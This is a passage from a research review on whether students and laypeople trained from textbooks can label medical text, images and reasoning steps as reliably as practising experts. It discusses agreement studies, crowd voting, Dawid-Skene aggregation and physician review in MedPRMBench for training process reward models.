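Roberts and colleagues also trained a larger pool of annotators, which included practising clinicians, medical informaticians and final-year medical students. Seven of them labelled five documents after an initial two and a half hours of training. They agreed with the reference on terms 83% to 91% of the time, much like the two developers (85% and 89%). They found linking facts harder, and agreed with the reference on links only 52% to 71% of the time. The developers reached 74% and 87% on links, partly because the reference came from their own labels. The paper doesn't separate the scores by background, so we can't tell how the students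 compared with the clinicians.

Some recent comparisons are no larger. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026) had a cardiology expert correct the labels on 10 French heart-failure notes and a non-expert correct 50. The non-expert also labelled the expert's 10 notes as a check. The researchers trained a model on the non-expert's labels and on automatic ones, but did not report how well the two annotators agreed.

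### Describing an image and interpreting it

Radiologists distinguish between describing what an X-ray shows and interpreting it. "Infiltrate" describes a hazy area, while "pneumonia" is an interpretation of what caused it. In the study of 200 reports, "infiltrate" was among the labels on which annotators most often agreed with the reference, but "pneumonia/infection" was not. This fits radiologists' habit of hedging about pneumonia.

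The same Copenhagen group had already found this pattern with images. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022) asked six radiologists to label 100 chest X-rays without any information about the patients. Two had one or two years' experience, two had three to ten, and two had more than ten. The two novices used the broad label "decreased translucency" on 31 and 51 images, while the most experienced pair never used it. The most experienced pair used "infectious infiltrate", which names a cause, on 13 and 30 images, while the novices each used it on two at most.

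The novices' broad labels may have been correct, since a lung with pneumonia does look whiter than normal. But a concept bottleneck model trained on these labels would learn to detect an abnormality, not to identify it.

The agreement scores for "infectious infiltrate" are misleading on their own. On a version of kappa adjusted for rare labels, the novices scored 0.96 and the experienced pair 0.24. The novices agreed because they almost never used the label, and never both used it on the same image. Positive agreement, which ignores images that neither reader labelled, was 0 for the novices and only 0.14 for the experienced pair. Among the individual labels, only "pneumothorax", "pleural effusion" and "normal" exceeded 0.5 across all six readers.

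Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, analysed the labels for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and an enlarged heart. Overall kappa was 0.87, and they found no significant difference between experience levels, though with two readers per level this is weak evidence that none exists. They suggest that less experienced clinicians might do this work adequately. But average positive agreement was only 0.25. Most of these findings were rare, so the high kappa mainly reflects agreement that they were absent. The novices' positive agreement on which images were normal was 0.27, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for the more experienced pairs.

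In a German study with more people at each level, Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025) asked five medical students, five junior radiologists and five senior radiologists to outline structures on 53 intensive care X-rays (*Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*). They used the Dice score to compare these outlines with a consensus of three other senior radiologists. The score is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1.

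On the heart, the students averaged 0.867 and the seniors 0.885. On the superior vena cava, a large vein that is hard to see on an X-ray, the students scored 0.48 and the seniors 0.73. On the hazy areas caused by pneumonia, the students averaged 0.52, the juniors 0.62 and the seniors 0.63. The students missed the hazy area almost entirely in 16.4% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the juniors and 4.8% for the seniors.

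Most of the improvement on pneumonia came between medical school and the first few years of radiology, with almost none afterwards. This is consistent with some early practice mattering a great deal and seniority mattering little, but also with the more ordinary explanation that residents receive specialist teaching. Every reader already knew that the patients had pneumonia, so the students had trouble seeing where it was. That difficulty may have little to do with how well they would judge a written reasoning step.

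One junior radiologist ignored the instructions for outlining the lungs and did far worse than the others, which lowered the juniors' average for the lungs to 0.866, below the students' 0.890. The study of 200 reports had only one annotator from each level of training. If this study had also used only one, and that person had been the junior, its results would have seemed to show that medical students outline lungs better than radiologists.

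### Trained laypeople

In *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, published in September 2026, Margue, Chandelon and colleagues asked eight people to outline the kidney in 454 images from operations to remove kidney tumours. Two were junior urologists who regularly assisted in these operations, two were physicians, two were medical engineers and two were laypeople with no medical background. All eight had taken the same course and passed the same tests. An expert surgeon supplied the reference outlines.

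One junior urologist produced an outline with a Dice score above 0.8 on 83.9% of images, and the other did so on 77.1%. The engineers reached 77.5% and 77.3%, the physicians 73.1% and 72.3%, and the laypeople 72.3% and 70.0%. The urologists' advantage was modest and came mostly from one of them. The paper describes the physicians inconsistently, first as doctors from other specialties without expertise in the operation and later as senior surgeons. If the first description is right, this is another case in which practice in a different specialty gave little advantage, since trained laypeople did almost as well.

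Finding the edge of a kidney is a descriptive task, and laypeople may do worse when they have to spot a subtle sign. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024) used a crowd to look for B-lines, bright streaks on an ultrasound scan that can indicate fluid in the lungs. Overall, the crowd's combined opinion was about as good as an individual expert's. The crowd did better than the experts on clips without B-lines, which made up more than half the data, but worse on clips with distinct B-lines. The experts might have come out ahead on a dataset with more abnormal clips, just as the clinician in the CLEF comparison might have if more of the links had required medical knowledge.

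Some evidence suggests that models benefit more from medical annotators than from non-medical ones. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* (2025) started with one medical annotator and added either a second medical annotator or three non-medical ones. Adding the second medical annotator raised one model's Dice score by 9.2%, and adding the three non-medical annotators raised it by 5.8%. But the study was comparing detailed labels with simplified ones, so the difference may be due as much to the kind of label as to who made it.

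### How much experts disagree

Any gap between experts and annotators who learned from textbooks has to be judged against the gaps between experts, which can be large. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Tests* (2025), eight senior lung specialists interpreted the same lung function tests. Their agreement was 0.46 (kappa), and their individual accuracy against the reference ranged from 54% to 79%, so a student who scored 65% would have been about average in that group.

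In the 2022 chest X-ray study, one of the most experienced radiologists marked atelectasis on 50 of the 100 images, while none of the other five marked it on more than 25. The guidelines had not said whether to count thin, linear areas of collapse, which may explain much of the difference. When the radiologists relabelled all the images at least three weeks later, infection was among the labels on which they agreed least with their own earlier judgements. Labels in intensive care are also inconsistent. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, attribute inconsistent labels from even highly experienced clinicians to bias, differences of judgement and slips.

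Errors in the reference labels usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose that each item has two possible labels, that an annotator is right with probability a and the reference with probability r, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the reference labels are right 90% of the time, an expert with 95% accuracy will agree with them on 86% of items and a student with 85% accuracy on 78%, so the true gap of ten points is measured as eight. If the reference labels are right only 70% of the time, the measured gap shrinks to four points, which a study of 100 images could easily miss.

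Habits that an expert shares with the colleagues who set the reference widen the gap instead, as they can in script concordance tests. The six-year radiologist's score of 0.77 might partly reflect this advantage. We can't separate it from better reading in the comparison of 200 reports, because the researchers did not check the labels against the X-rays or the patients' later diagnoses.

Experts also differ in how strict they are, which matters especially for step labels. For *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* (2026), two experts marked 51 statements that language models had extracted from medical text as correct or incorrect. They agreed on only 55%, with a kappa of 0.05, because one was consistently stricter than the other. At that point, a student's score would have depended mainly on which expert supplied the reference labels. A written rubric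 later brought the experts' judgments much closer together.

### Scatter and shift

Less experienced people often disagree more with one another. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), five emergency specialists and five residents read the same heart tracings for signs of a blocked artery. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.399 among the specialists and 0.086 among the residents, which is barely better than chance. The German medical students also agreed less with each other than the senior radiologists did when outlining pneumonia.

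If this scatter is mostly random error, it should harm a model less than a systematic shift like the one in the hedge study. The novice radiologists' preference for broad labels also looks like a shared shift, although there were only two novices.

Step labels on clinical text are probably more like the hedge ratings and the CLEF links than outlines of a kidney. The comparisons give little reason to insist on a practising expert for steps that restate a finding in the record, and a careful student may well label these better than a doctor from another specialty. A shared misreading is most plausible in steps about what a hedge implies or what caused an opacity, but the only direct evidence for it is a small difference between people with and without medical training in one study of single sentences. Nobody in these comparisons judged a chain of reasoning, and most of the students were well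 into their training.

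## Whether instructions, training and voting can replace practice

Practice may not be the only way to learn a domain convention. A habit shared by a whole profession should be regular enough to describe, and reading the description takes far less time than picking up the habit. For example, a radiology resident may need to read colleagues' reports for months to learn what "cannot be excluded" conveys, but a labelling project could tell its annotators in one sentence to mark any condition that follows the phrase as uncertain.

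Practising experts often need instructions too. The two experts who judged statements extracted from medical text agreed far more once they had a written rubric. A student with good instructions might label more consistently than a consultant with none. If five students cost less than one consultant, a project could have all five label every item and take the majority's answer, which may cancel out their individual mistakes.

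### Rules for finding medications

In 2009 the American research centre i2b2 held a competition for software that extracts medication details from discharge summaries, the notes hospital doctors write when a patient leaves. As Halgrim, Xia and colleagues explain in *Extracting Medication Information from Discharge Summaries* (2010), the software had to find each drug the patient was taking, its dose, frequency and duration, how the patient took it, and why. The organisers asked the competitors to produce the correct labels needed to score the entries.

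*Community annotation experiment for ground truth generation for the i2b2 medication challenge* (2010) reports an experiment in which the organisers gave participants guidelines and a small set of labelled summaries, and each participant then labelled ten more. Two people from different teams labelled each summary, and someone from a third team settled their disagreements. The participants agreed with one another about as well as expert annotators did. Their final labels scored above 0.90 against the experts' labels on the F-measure, which combines the share of the participants' labels that matched the experts' with the share of the experts' labels that the participants found.

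The task suited written rules. For example, annotators had to ignore drugs listed under headings such as family history or allergic reactions, which anyone who can read a heading can do. The organisers had also tested the guidelines on people who might use them. According to *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities* (Savkov, Carroll and colleagues, 2016), a group of medical students labelled a few summaries, and the organisers revised the guidelines in response to their feedback.

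The community annotators may have had trouble with the harder labels despite their high score. The reason for a drug is often the only detail that requires the reader to connect two facts, such as nitroglycerin and the "vague chest discomfort" a line or two earlier. Reasons made up 1,342 of the 22,041 details in the competition's test set, so an annotator who missed every reason and got everything else right would have an overall F-measure of about 0.97. The community annotators also started from the combined output of three of the competing programs. When the experts worked from the same output, any mistake that both groups left uncorrected would have counted as agreement.

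Rules seem to work less well when annotators have to decide what role a fact plays. For *An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* (Sanchez-Graillet, Witte and colleagues, 2022), four annotators without medical expertise labelled 211 abstracts of drug trials. The researchers gave them guidelines and training, and covered only two diseases, glaucoma and type 2 diabetes, so that the annotators could learn the usual concepts. The annotators agreed well on which words named drugs, with a kappa of 0.83 for glaucoma and 0.91 for diabetes.

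The annotators were less reliable at identifying each drug's role in a trial. In one abstract, patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled on metformin received a new drug. Taking metformin was a condition for entering the trial, but an annotator recorded it as a treatment being tested. In another trial, patients took brimonidine and timolol as a single combined medicine, but annotators sometimes recorded two treatments. Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues attribute such errors to annotators understanding the concepts differently from the guidelines. The annotators had a rule but didn't recognise that it applied to the sentence they were annotating.

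### Longer instructions and better examples

One response to such errors is to write longer guidelines. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested whether that helps. They had people outline medical instruments in 14,040 images from operations, using one of three sets of instructions. The first was a minimal text, the second added more detailed descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases, and the third added example pictures to the second. The annotators were 156 employees of four labelling companies and 708 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

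The longer text made no significant difference. Severe errors, meaning outlines that scored zero against the reference, rose by a median of 0.4% across the five groups of workers. Adding pictures to the longer text cut severe errors by a median of 33.9%, and all five groups improved. The pictures helped mainly with difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping objects. Once an annotator had found the instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the outline.

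Who did the work mattered even more than the instructions. With other factors held constant, the odds of a severe error were 91% lower for company employees than for Mechanical Turk workers. The paper calls the employees "professional annotators", but they labelled data for a living, and nothing suggests that they had worked in an operating theatre. No surgeons took part, so we can't tell how much the pictures would have narrowed the gap between labellers and surgeons.

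For step labels, the nearest equivalent of a picture is a worked case that gives a reasoning step, an expert's verdict and the reason for the verdict. This experiment did not test worked cases, and an unusual view of an instrument may be easier to learn from an example than an unusual use of a medical rule. But *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, cites studies of text annotation in which chosen examples and feedback helped novices become more consistent.

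### Fifteen crowd workers and one medical student

Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, go further and claim that enough annotators can make up for a lack of expertise. They took sentences from medical abstracts and asked how two terms in each were related, for example whether a drug treated a disease or a disease caused a symptom. Fifteen crowd workers labelled each sentence, choosing from 12 relations, "other" and "none".

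Their method, CrowdTruth, keeps a record of how divided the crowd was. Each relation in a sentence receives a score:

score = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every option)

If ten workers choose "cause" and five choose "associated with", "cause" scores 0.89 and "associated with" scores 0.45. If all 15 choose "cause", it scores 1. The researchers gave ambiguous sentences less weight when training a model to recognise the relations. On the 975 sentences that also had expert labels, a model trained on the crowd's labels did as well as one trained on the experts' labels.

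But the "experts" were third-year medical students who had just taken a licensing exam, and only one of them labelled each sentence. Most had probably spent little time treating patients, so they were close to being secondhand annotators themselves. The experiment shows that 15 laypeople can match one medical student on sentences from edited, published prose. It did not test practising doctors or the clipped language of hospital notes.

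The same problem affects an earlier study that Dumitrache and colleagues cite in support, *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development*. Crowd workers labelled medications in clinical trial announcements, and their labels did not differ significantly from the expert reference. Two people with bachelor's degrees had produced that reference, each working for 40 days. Their care may have made the labels excellent, but the crowd was still matching other people who had learned the task from instructions.

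Dumitrache and colleagues also object to strict guidelines because they can force annotators to agree about ambiguous sentences. A rule that "cannot be excluded" always means "uncertain" would raise agreement between students, but their labels would no longer distinguish a routine hedge from one by a radiologist who hedges only when worried.

### What annotators learn on the job

Annotators might pick up a field's conventions as they work. Two studies from 2026 bear on this, though neither is medical.

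In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers, whom the researchers counted as non-experts. After some training, everyone labelled 30 dialogues, worked through about 175 more, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

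The experts' labels became more detailed the second time. The average number of possible consequences they listed per dialogue rose from 2.28 to 3.27, and they noted more intentions and reactions. The non-experts' average went from 2.45 to 2.51, which was not a significant change. Agreement on the techniques rose slightly among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and barely changed among the non-experts, from 0.290 to 0.286.

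The non-experts did learn something, since the free-text answers became more detailed in every group. Everyone also became more certain of their labels, including the groups whose agreement had not improved. The study had no reference labels, so a longer list of consequences may not be more accurate. The annotators also received little correction, which makes the study better evidence about repetition than about teaching. The researchers held one session to answer questions after the first round, and deliberately discussed no example dialogues in it.

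*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The task was to record what each sentence praised or criticised, such as the food or the service. The expert was a doctoral student experienced in this kind of labelling, so the comparison concerns skill at the task, not practice in a trade.

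Two of the students misread the guidelines in the same way. When a sentence did not mention a category, they marked the category as neutral instead of leaving it blank. Three students labelled each sentence and the majority decided, so this error would be outvoted if one of the three made it but would become the final label if two did. Agreement scores would not distinguish the two situations, because in both only one pair of students agrees. The researchers later added a warning to the crowd workers' screen, which is an easy fix once somebody has noticed the error.

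The language model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled every sentence five times, and its runs agreed far more than the people did. On the harder version of the task, which also required marking the exact words, its average agreement was 90%, compared with 50% for the students and 32% for the crowd workers. Yet when the researchers trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each set of labels, the students' labels gave better results than Gemma's (69.3 against 66.2), and the expert's gave the best (71.5). Gemma's labels did better only when Gemma itself used them as examples, probably because they matched the way it already labelled.

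### Which errors a vote removes

Suppose five students label each reasoning step as sound or wrong, and the majority label is used. On ordinary steps, each student is right 80% of the time. On the 10% of steps where the textbook is misleading, such as those that depend on a routine hedge, each is right only 30% of the time. The students work independently, so one student's error on a step doesn't make another's more likely.

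If each voter is right with probability p, the chance that at least three of the five are right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.8 this comes to about 94%, and for p = 0.3 to about 16%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% for a single student (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%) to about 86% for the vote, while accuracy on the misleading steps falls from 30% to 16%. In a set of 1,000 steps, the errors would be:

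| | One student | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 ordinary steps | 180 | 52 |
| Errors on 100 misleading steps | 70 | 84 |
| All errors | 250 | 136 |

The vote removes random errors on ordinary steps, which most voters get right, but entrenches the shared error on misleading steps, which most get wrong. More voters would strengthen both effects. With 15, the number CrowdTruth used, overall accuracy would reach 90%, but accuracy on the misleading steps would fall to 5%. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would see steady improvement and miss this decline.

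Real students would make some of the same random errors at the same time, because of fatigue or an unclear guideline, so voting would remove fewer of them than this. A vote among six annotators of chest X-ray reports removed many labels that only one person had used, but those annotators had different backgrounds, so they shared fewer habits than five students from one course would.

Replacing one of the five students with a practising expert who is right on 90% of the misleading steps raises the panel's accuracy on those steps only from 16% to 32%. The panel does far worse than the expert would alone because the four remaining students often outvote her.

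Voting also changes what a PRM learns. Suppose the misleading steps are all sound and the PRM can recognise them as a group. It would learn to score them at about 0.30, the share of "sound" labels, if trained on every student's separate label, but at about 0.16 if trained on the majority verdicts. Keeping the separate labels preserves a little more of the doubt, though 0.30 is still far too low for a sound step.

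### Weighing annotators by their estimated accuracy

A simple vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. Their model assumes that every item has a hidden true label and that every annotator has a table of error rates, such as how often they call a sound step wrong or a wrong step sound.

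The method usually begins with the majority's answers as a first guess at the truth. It then repeats two calculations:

1. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guess.
2. Update the guess for each item, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.

The calculations continue until the estimates stop changing. In the second one, the probability that an item's true label is t is proportional to:

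(how common t is) × (each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if t is true, all multiplied together)

Suppose the model estimates that one annotator is 95% accurate and two others are 60% accurate. The first marks a step as sound, and the other two mark it as wrong. If sound and wrong steps are equally common, the odds that the step is sound are 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8 to 1, so the more accurate annotator's label outweighs the other two. Later models of this kind, some of which Dumitrache and colleagues mention, also estimate how difficult each item is.

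Methods that combine annotators' votes work well when annotators make different mistakes, because careless annotators then stand out by disagreeing with everyone else. An error that nearly all the annotators share can't be detected this way. If 19 students and one radiologist label a reasoning step about atelectasis and only the radiologist calls it sound, either the radiologist has made a mistake or the students share a misconception. Nothing in the labels suggests that the misconception is more likely, and a method that starts from the majority will conclude that the radiologist is wrong.

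The radiologist then loses influence over other steps too. If the students all make the same error on 10% of steps and she never makes it, the model will estimate her error rate to be at least 10%. Models that estimate difficulty may also rate the misleading steps as easy, because almost everyone gives the same answer. CrowdTruth's score has the same weakness, since it counts unanimity as evidence that a sentence is clear.

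The project needs some labels from outside the group to break the tie. If practising experts have settled the right answers for a sample of steps, the model can use them to estimate how often the students go wrong. But the basic version of Dawid and Skene's model gives each annotator the same error rates for all kinds of item. A student who is excellent on most steps and nearly always wrong about hedges would look fairly reliable throughout, unless the project estimated error rates for hedged steps separately, which requires somebody to suspect that hedges are a problem.

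Testing annotators before hiring them, as OpenAI did for PRM800K, has a similar limit. A test will screen out people who misread hedges only if it includes hedged statements and a practising expert has checked the answer key.

### Rules, cases and corrections

Annotators can probably learn a convention from instructions when something in the text shows that it applies. Examples are the i2b2 rule about section headings and a rule that "cannot be excluded" means uncertain. The second rule would have corrected the student's concept label for pneumonia in the invented case of the surgical patient. A table giving the usual strength of each hedge could also reduce the small difference that Scott and colleagues found between readers with and without medical training.

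A practising expert still has to supply or check the rules in the annotation guidelines. If the guideline writer learned the field from the same textbook as the annotators, the guidelines may contain the same misreading, and every annotator who follows them will repeat it.

Conventions about what a writer leaves unsaid are harder to put into rules, as the CLEF team found. Deciding whether a general rule fits a particular patient is hardest of all. Guidelines could list the exceptions to a rule, such as the effect of steroids or stress on the white-cell count, but the list would soon be too long to remember. Students would still need the habit of looking for exceptions.

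Cases and corrections seem the better way to teach that habit, though the evidence is indirect. The pictures in the surgical experiment helped most on difficult images. In the restaurant study, the two experienced annotators who produced the test labels met after each batch to discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. Their agreement on the harder task rose from 63% in the first batch to 77% in the fifth, but they converged mostly on which words to mark, and they could have converged on a mistake. None of these experiments had practising experts correct the step labels of people who had only studied the field, and then tested those people on new cases.

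Until somebody runs that experiment, a project that has only a few hours of a radiologist's time should probably have her correct the students' labels on hedges and postoperative findings, and explain each correction. That seems more useful than giving her one vote among five.

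## Who labelled the reasoning steps, and what expert review changed

The studies of instructions and voting used sentences, drug names and pictures rather than reasoning steps. Evidence about reasoning steps comes mainly from the teams that built step-label datasets, who usually report whom they hired and how they checked the work.

### How OpenAI screened its labellers

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues gave the PRM800K labellers written definitions of the three labels. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain only calculations that a reader could easily verify. A positive step also had to bring the solution closer. Every other step was negative. The paper's main text describes "neutral" more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. The team's best scoring method counted neutral steps as sound, so a labeller who followed the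 looser description would have taught the PRM to accept some misleading steps.

The written definitions let a labeller mark a correct step negative because it skipped too much working. This is reasonable in mathematics, but how easily a step can be verified depends on the reader. A radiologist and a student could both follow the instruction and still label a compressed step about atelectasis differently.

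Labellers saw the final answer to each problem but no worked solution. The team supplied answers to help labellers notice their own misunderstandings, and withheld worked solutions to avoid steering them towards one method.

Before the main phase, every labeller completed 30 test questions in which the researchers had marked the steps a labeller could reasonably call wrong. Only people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of labelling. They dropped people whose work quality fell too far and wrote teaching material on common mistakes.

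The researchers set the reference labels, so this process taught labellers the researchers' conventions as well as testing their mathematics. That does little harm when the researchers know the field. But if people who had studied medicine and never practised it ran a medical project this way, they would select annotators who shared their misreadings and retrain those who didn't. For example, a radiologist who accepted the atelectasis step would lose marks for it.

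An annotator could also meet the 75% threshold despite a consistent gap in understanding. If three of the 30 questions depended on reading a routine hedge correctly, someone who misread all three could still score 90%.

In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. These were the most informative solutions to label, because the PRM must have misrated at least one step. But finding them requires known answers. A hospital project without known answers could not pick out the convincing wrong solutions, so it would have no easy way to find the steps on which its PRM had learned the annotators' misreading.

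### Who labelled later datasets

Later teams relied more on annotators' qualifications. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematics look for the first wrong step in model-written solutions, many of them to olympiad problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 500 hours of human work on 200 solutions to recent competition problems. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers science and logic, and *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents that search the web and operate other software.

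| Dataset | Annotators | Help they received | Agreement | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (3,400 solutions) | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Reference solutions | First three unanimous on 48–67% of flawed solutions and 80–96% of sound ones, depending on the problem set | About 30% of solutions discarded |
| Hard2Verify (1,860 steps) | 52 people, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | Official solutions, the internet, software and AI models | – | Resolved in three rounds of review |
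| LSR-Ben (3,595 solutions) | Graduates, with a matching degree for science | One another's answers and reasons, after a disagreement | All three agreed on 72–92%, depending on the subject | About 15% of solutions discarded |
| AgentProcessBench (8,509 steps) | Computer science graduates with a year's experience of language models | Official solutions and labels from three AI models | 89.1% (kappa 0.77) | Settled by discussion |

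These agreement figures are not comparable. ProcessBench's cover only the solutions that were not discarded, and LSR-Ben's apparently measure agreement after annotators had seen one another's answers. In AgentProcessBench, both annotators saw the same three sets of model labels, which could have led them to make the same mistakes. Fan and colleagues reply that the final labels matched each model only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators were clearly not just copying. The annotators could still have copied on the steps they found hardest.

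ProcessBench kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. This makes the benchmark clean, but it removes solutions on which qualified people differ. In medicine, the same rule would probably discard many steps that depend on a hedge or an unstated assumption, and students would then seem to agree with practising experts more than they do.

The ProcessBench team didn't originally plan to show annotators reference solutions. But annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate, so the team supplied the solutions. They were struggling because the mathematics was hard, and a worked solution helps with that. It would be less help to a student who can follow the medicine but doesn't know whether a radiologist would object to a different route to the diagnosis.

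LSR-Ben's science annotators come closest to being secondhand annotators, since the team required a degree in the subject but not work experience in it. However, the science questions come from MMLU-Pro, which is a collection of exam-style questions. Someone with a chemistry degree is well prepared to check an answer to a chemistry exam, and these questions depend little on habits learned by working in the field.

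Sun and colleagues let annotators skip items they felt were beyond their knowledge. This protects only against gaps that annotators notice. A student who takes "cannot be excluded" as a warning doesn't realize they have misunderstood it, so they have no reason to skip the item.

Among the four sciences, biology had the largest share of errors caused by wrong background knowledge (43.5%) and the lowest rate of full agreement (76.2%). In physics, the figures were 19.6% and 87.2%. Annotators may agree more easily when they can redo a calculation than when they have to know a fact, but four subjects are too few to establish that.

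### What annotators can check on paper

The problem with annotators who learned a field from textbooks is hard to see in mathematics, because a reader can check most steps without knowing how mathematicians work in practice. A math question states everything the solution may use, so the reader only has to judge whether each step follows from what came before.

Annotators can check even the steps a model leaves out. Models in Hard2Verify sometimes wrote that the argument for one case also proved a second. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to confirm that it did, which they could do by working through the argument. Nobody can work out on paper, however, whether a colleague's hedge was routine.

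Mathematicians have conventions about how much a proof must spell out, and the datasets handle them differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Hard2Verify marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if the step's own logic is valid, whereas PRM800K stopped labelling at the first mistake. But a project can settle these matters with a written rule that someone who has never published a proof can apply.

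### Physicians checking planted errors

The best evidence on expert review comes from medicine. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from seven medical question sets. About half came with reasoning written by experts. For the rest, AI models wrote the reasoning, and the team kept only reasoning that reached the right answer.

Models then planted errors of 14 kinds in a copy of each chain, such as an invented test result, a changed number, a deleted safety check or an adult dose applied to a child. In one example, the altered chain contains an invented blood test result and relies on it in later steps. It still reaches the right diagnosis, a rare tumour, so outcome supervision would have given it full credit.

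A program compared the two versions and labelled every changed step as wrong. Then 86 practising physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the original reasoning and the labels. A second physician checked nearly every record, and these checkers corrected 17.1% of them.

The physicians also found mistakes in reasoning that was supposed to be sound, faulting 17.7% of the chains written by experts but only 5.3% of those written by models. The experts' chains may have concerned harder cases, and the models' chains had already passed a test of their final answers. The models' mistakes may also have been harder to spot in fluent, fully spelled-out prose.

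For MedPRMBench, two practising physicians independently reviewed the same 1,000 chains, all from the expert-written half. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69, and disagreed on about 880. Both started from the same proposed labels, and a physician who accepted the proposal was counted as having given those labels, so physicians labelling from scratch would probably have agreed less. A student who matched a physician on 80% of steps would therefore be hard to tell apart from another physician.

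### What the review did for the PRM

The MedPRMBench team tested the value of the review by training Qwen3-8B with and without it. Both versions used the same 6,870 questions and training procedure. The team trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 6,500 other questions.

| Average of three runs | With physician review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 76.7% | 70.1% |
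| Sound chains with at least one false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Sound steps accepted in chains with planted errors | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| First error located, with no earlier false alarm | 88.3% | 88.5% |

Physicians reviewed data that a program had already labelled. Their review raised the share of wrong steps that the PRM caught by 6.55 points and cut false alarms on fully sound chains by more than half.

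The review had a more mixed effect on false alarms than the second row suggests. In chains with planted errors, the PRM trained on reviewed labels wrongly flagged about two more sound steps in every hundred. The published scores imply that these chains contain roughly 37,000 sound steps, so it raised about 700 extra false alarms there. However, about 230 fewer sound chains had any false alarms. The two-point difference varied considerably between runs, but the review did not clearly reduce the total number of false alarms.

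This experiment compares physician review with no review. It does not compare practising physicians with reviewers who learned medicine from textbooks, and some of the improvement probably didn't require clinical experience. For example, the program labelled every changed step as wrong, so it would have given that label even to a step that a model had only reworded. A careful medical student could correct that label, and sometimes a layperson could too.

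The reviewed PRM also had an advantage in the test, because the same group of physicians reviewed both its training labels and the test labels. Any habit they shared, sound or not, would appear in both sets, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. Where physicians corrected the original reasoning, a model also rewrote the faulty steps in the chain, so the two versions of the PRM probably differed in more than their labels.

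### Missing steps and ignored patients

Even after training on reviewed labels, the PRM was much better at detecting incorrect statements than omissions. It caught 97.5% of steps with an altered number, but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites, such as considering whether a patient's kidneys can tolerate contrast dye before recommending a CT scan that uses it.

The PRM's detection rate for missing safety checks was 20 points higher when its training data included examples of them than when it was trained on an equally large set with none. The share of sound chains it wrongly flagged also rose, by 1.6 points.

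Clinicians often leave checks unmentioned. A doctor who writes "CT with contrast" may have looked at the kidney tests a minute earlier. Whether the omission is an error depends on what colleagues in the field conventionally take for granted. A PRM that marks every unwritten check as an error would penalise reasoning that a practising physician finds clear, while one that never does would miss dangerous omissions. Labels from practitioners should be especially valuable here, but the reported results don't break down the review's effect by type of error.

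A further test casts doubt on how much clinical judgement the PRM had learned. The team replaced each question with an unrelated one of similar length and left the reasoning unchanged. The PRM gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. Even when the error was ignoring the patient's circumstances, the verdict stayed the same 96.6% of the time.

One explanation is that the chains restate the important facts about the patient, so the PRM can often find a contradiction without the question. Another is that planted errors have a recognisable style. This is supported by a simple classifier that, using only the words of a single step, distinguished wrong steps from sound ones well above chance, even when the two were matched for length and position. Under either explanation, high scores on these chains are weak evidence that the PRM would detect a correct general rule applied to the wrong patient,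 the error that script theory predicts textbook-trained annotators will miss.

The team acknowledges that planted errors may differ from those clinicians and models make naturally. The questions also leave out specialised settings such as radiology reporting, where the conventions about hedging would matter most.

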